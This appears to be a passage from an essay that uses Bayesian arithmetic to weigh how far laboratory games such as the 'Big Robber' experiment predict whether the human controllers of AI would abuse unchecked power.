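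Nobody has measured r for controllers of AI. The correlation of 0.14 between games and behaviour outside them is a different quantity, which measures how well games distinguish between individuals. A game could be useless for that and still show correctly that most people take what they can. But the weak correlations and the differences between students and controllers make it hard to defend a value of r close to 1.

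Repeating the Big Robber experiment with more students would not help much. Al-Ubaydli and List argue that a few successful replications greatly increase the probability that a finding is true, and the Big Robber result has already held up in Innsbruck. The table is based on the assumption that this result is true, but more student sessions would not settle whether it matters for controllers. Experiments with people who already hold real power, or with much larger losses for the victims, would be more informative.

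The 80% and 20% are also guesses. If the options in Cologne encouraged taking, even people who would normally hold back might have taken a lot. If the 20% should be 40%, the result is only twice as likely if the grim view is true as if it is false. Somebody who starts out 50% confident in the grim view should then end at 67% if the laboratory is fully relevant, and at about 58% if there is an even chance that it is. The second figure assumes that the result had a 60% chance of occurring if the laboratory isn't relevant.

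Hopeful results should be discounted in the same way. If a laboratory is too unlike a position of unchecked power for the behavior of the Cologne robbers to count as evidence, then the behavior of dictators who gave a stranger $3 isn't very reassuring either. But people usually behave better when they know that researchers will see the results, so greed in a laboratory is somewhat stronger evidence than kindness, provided that the options didn't encourage greed.
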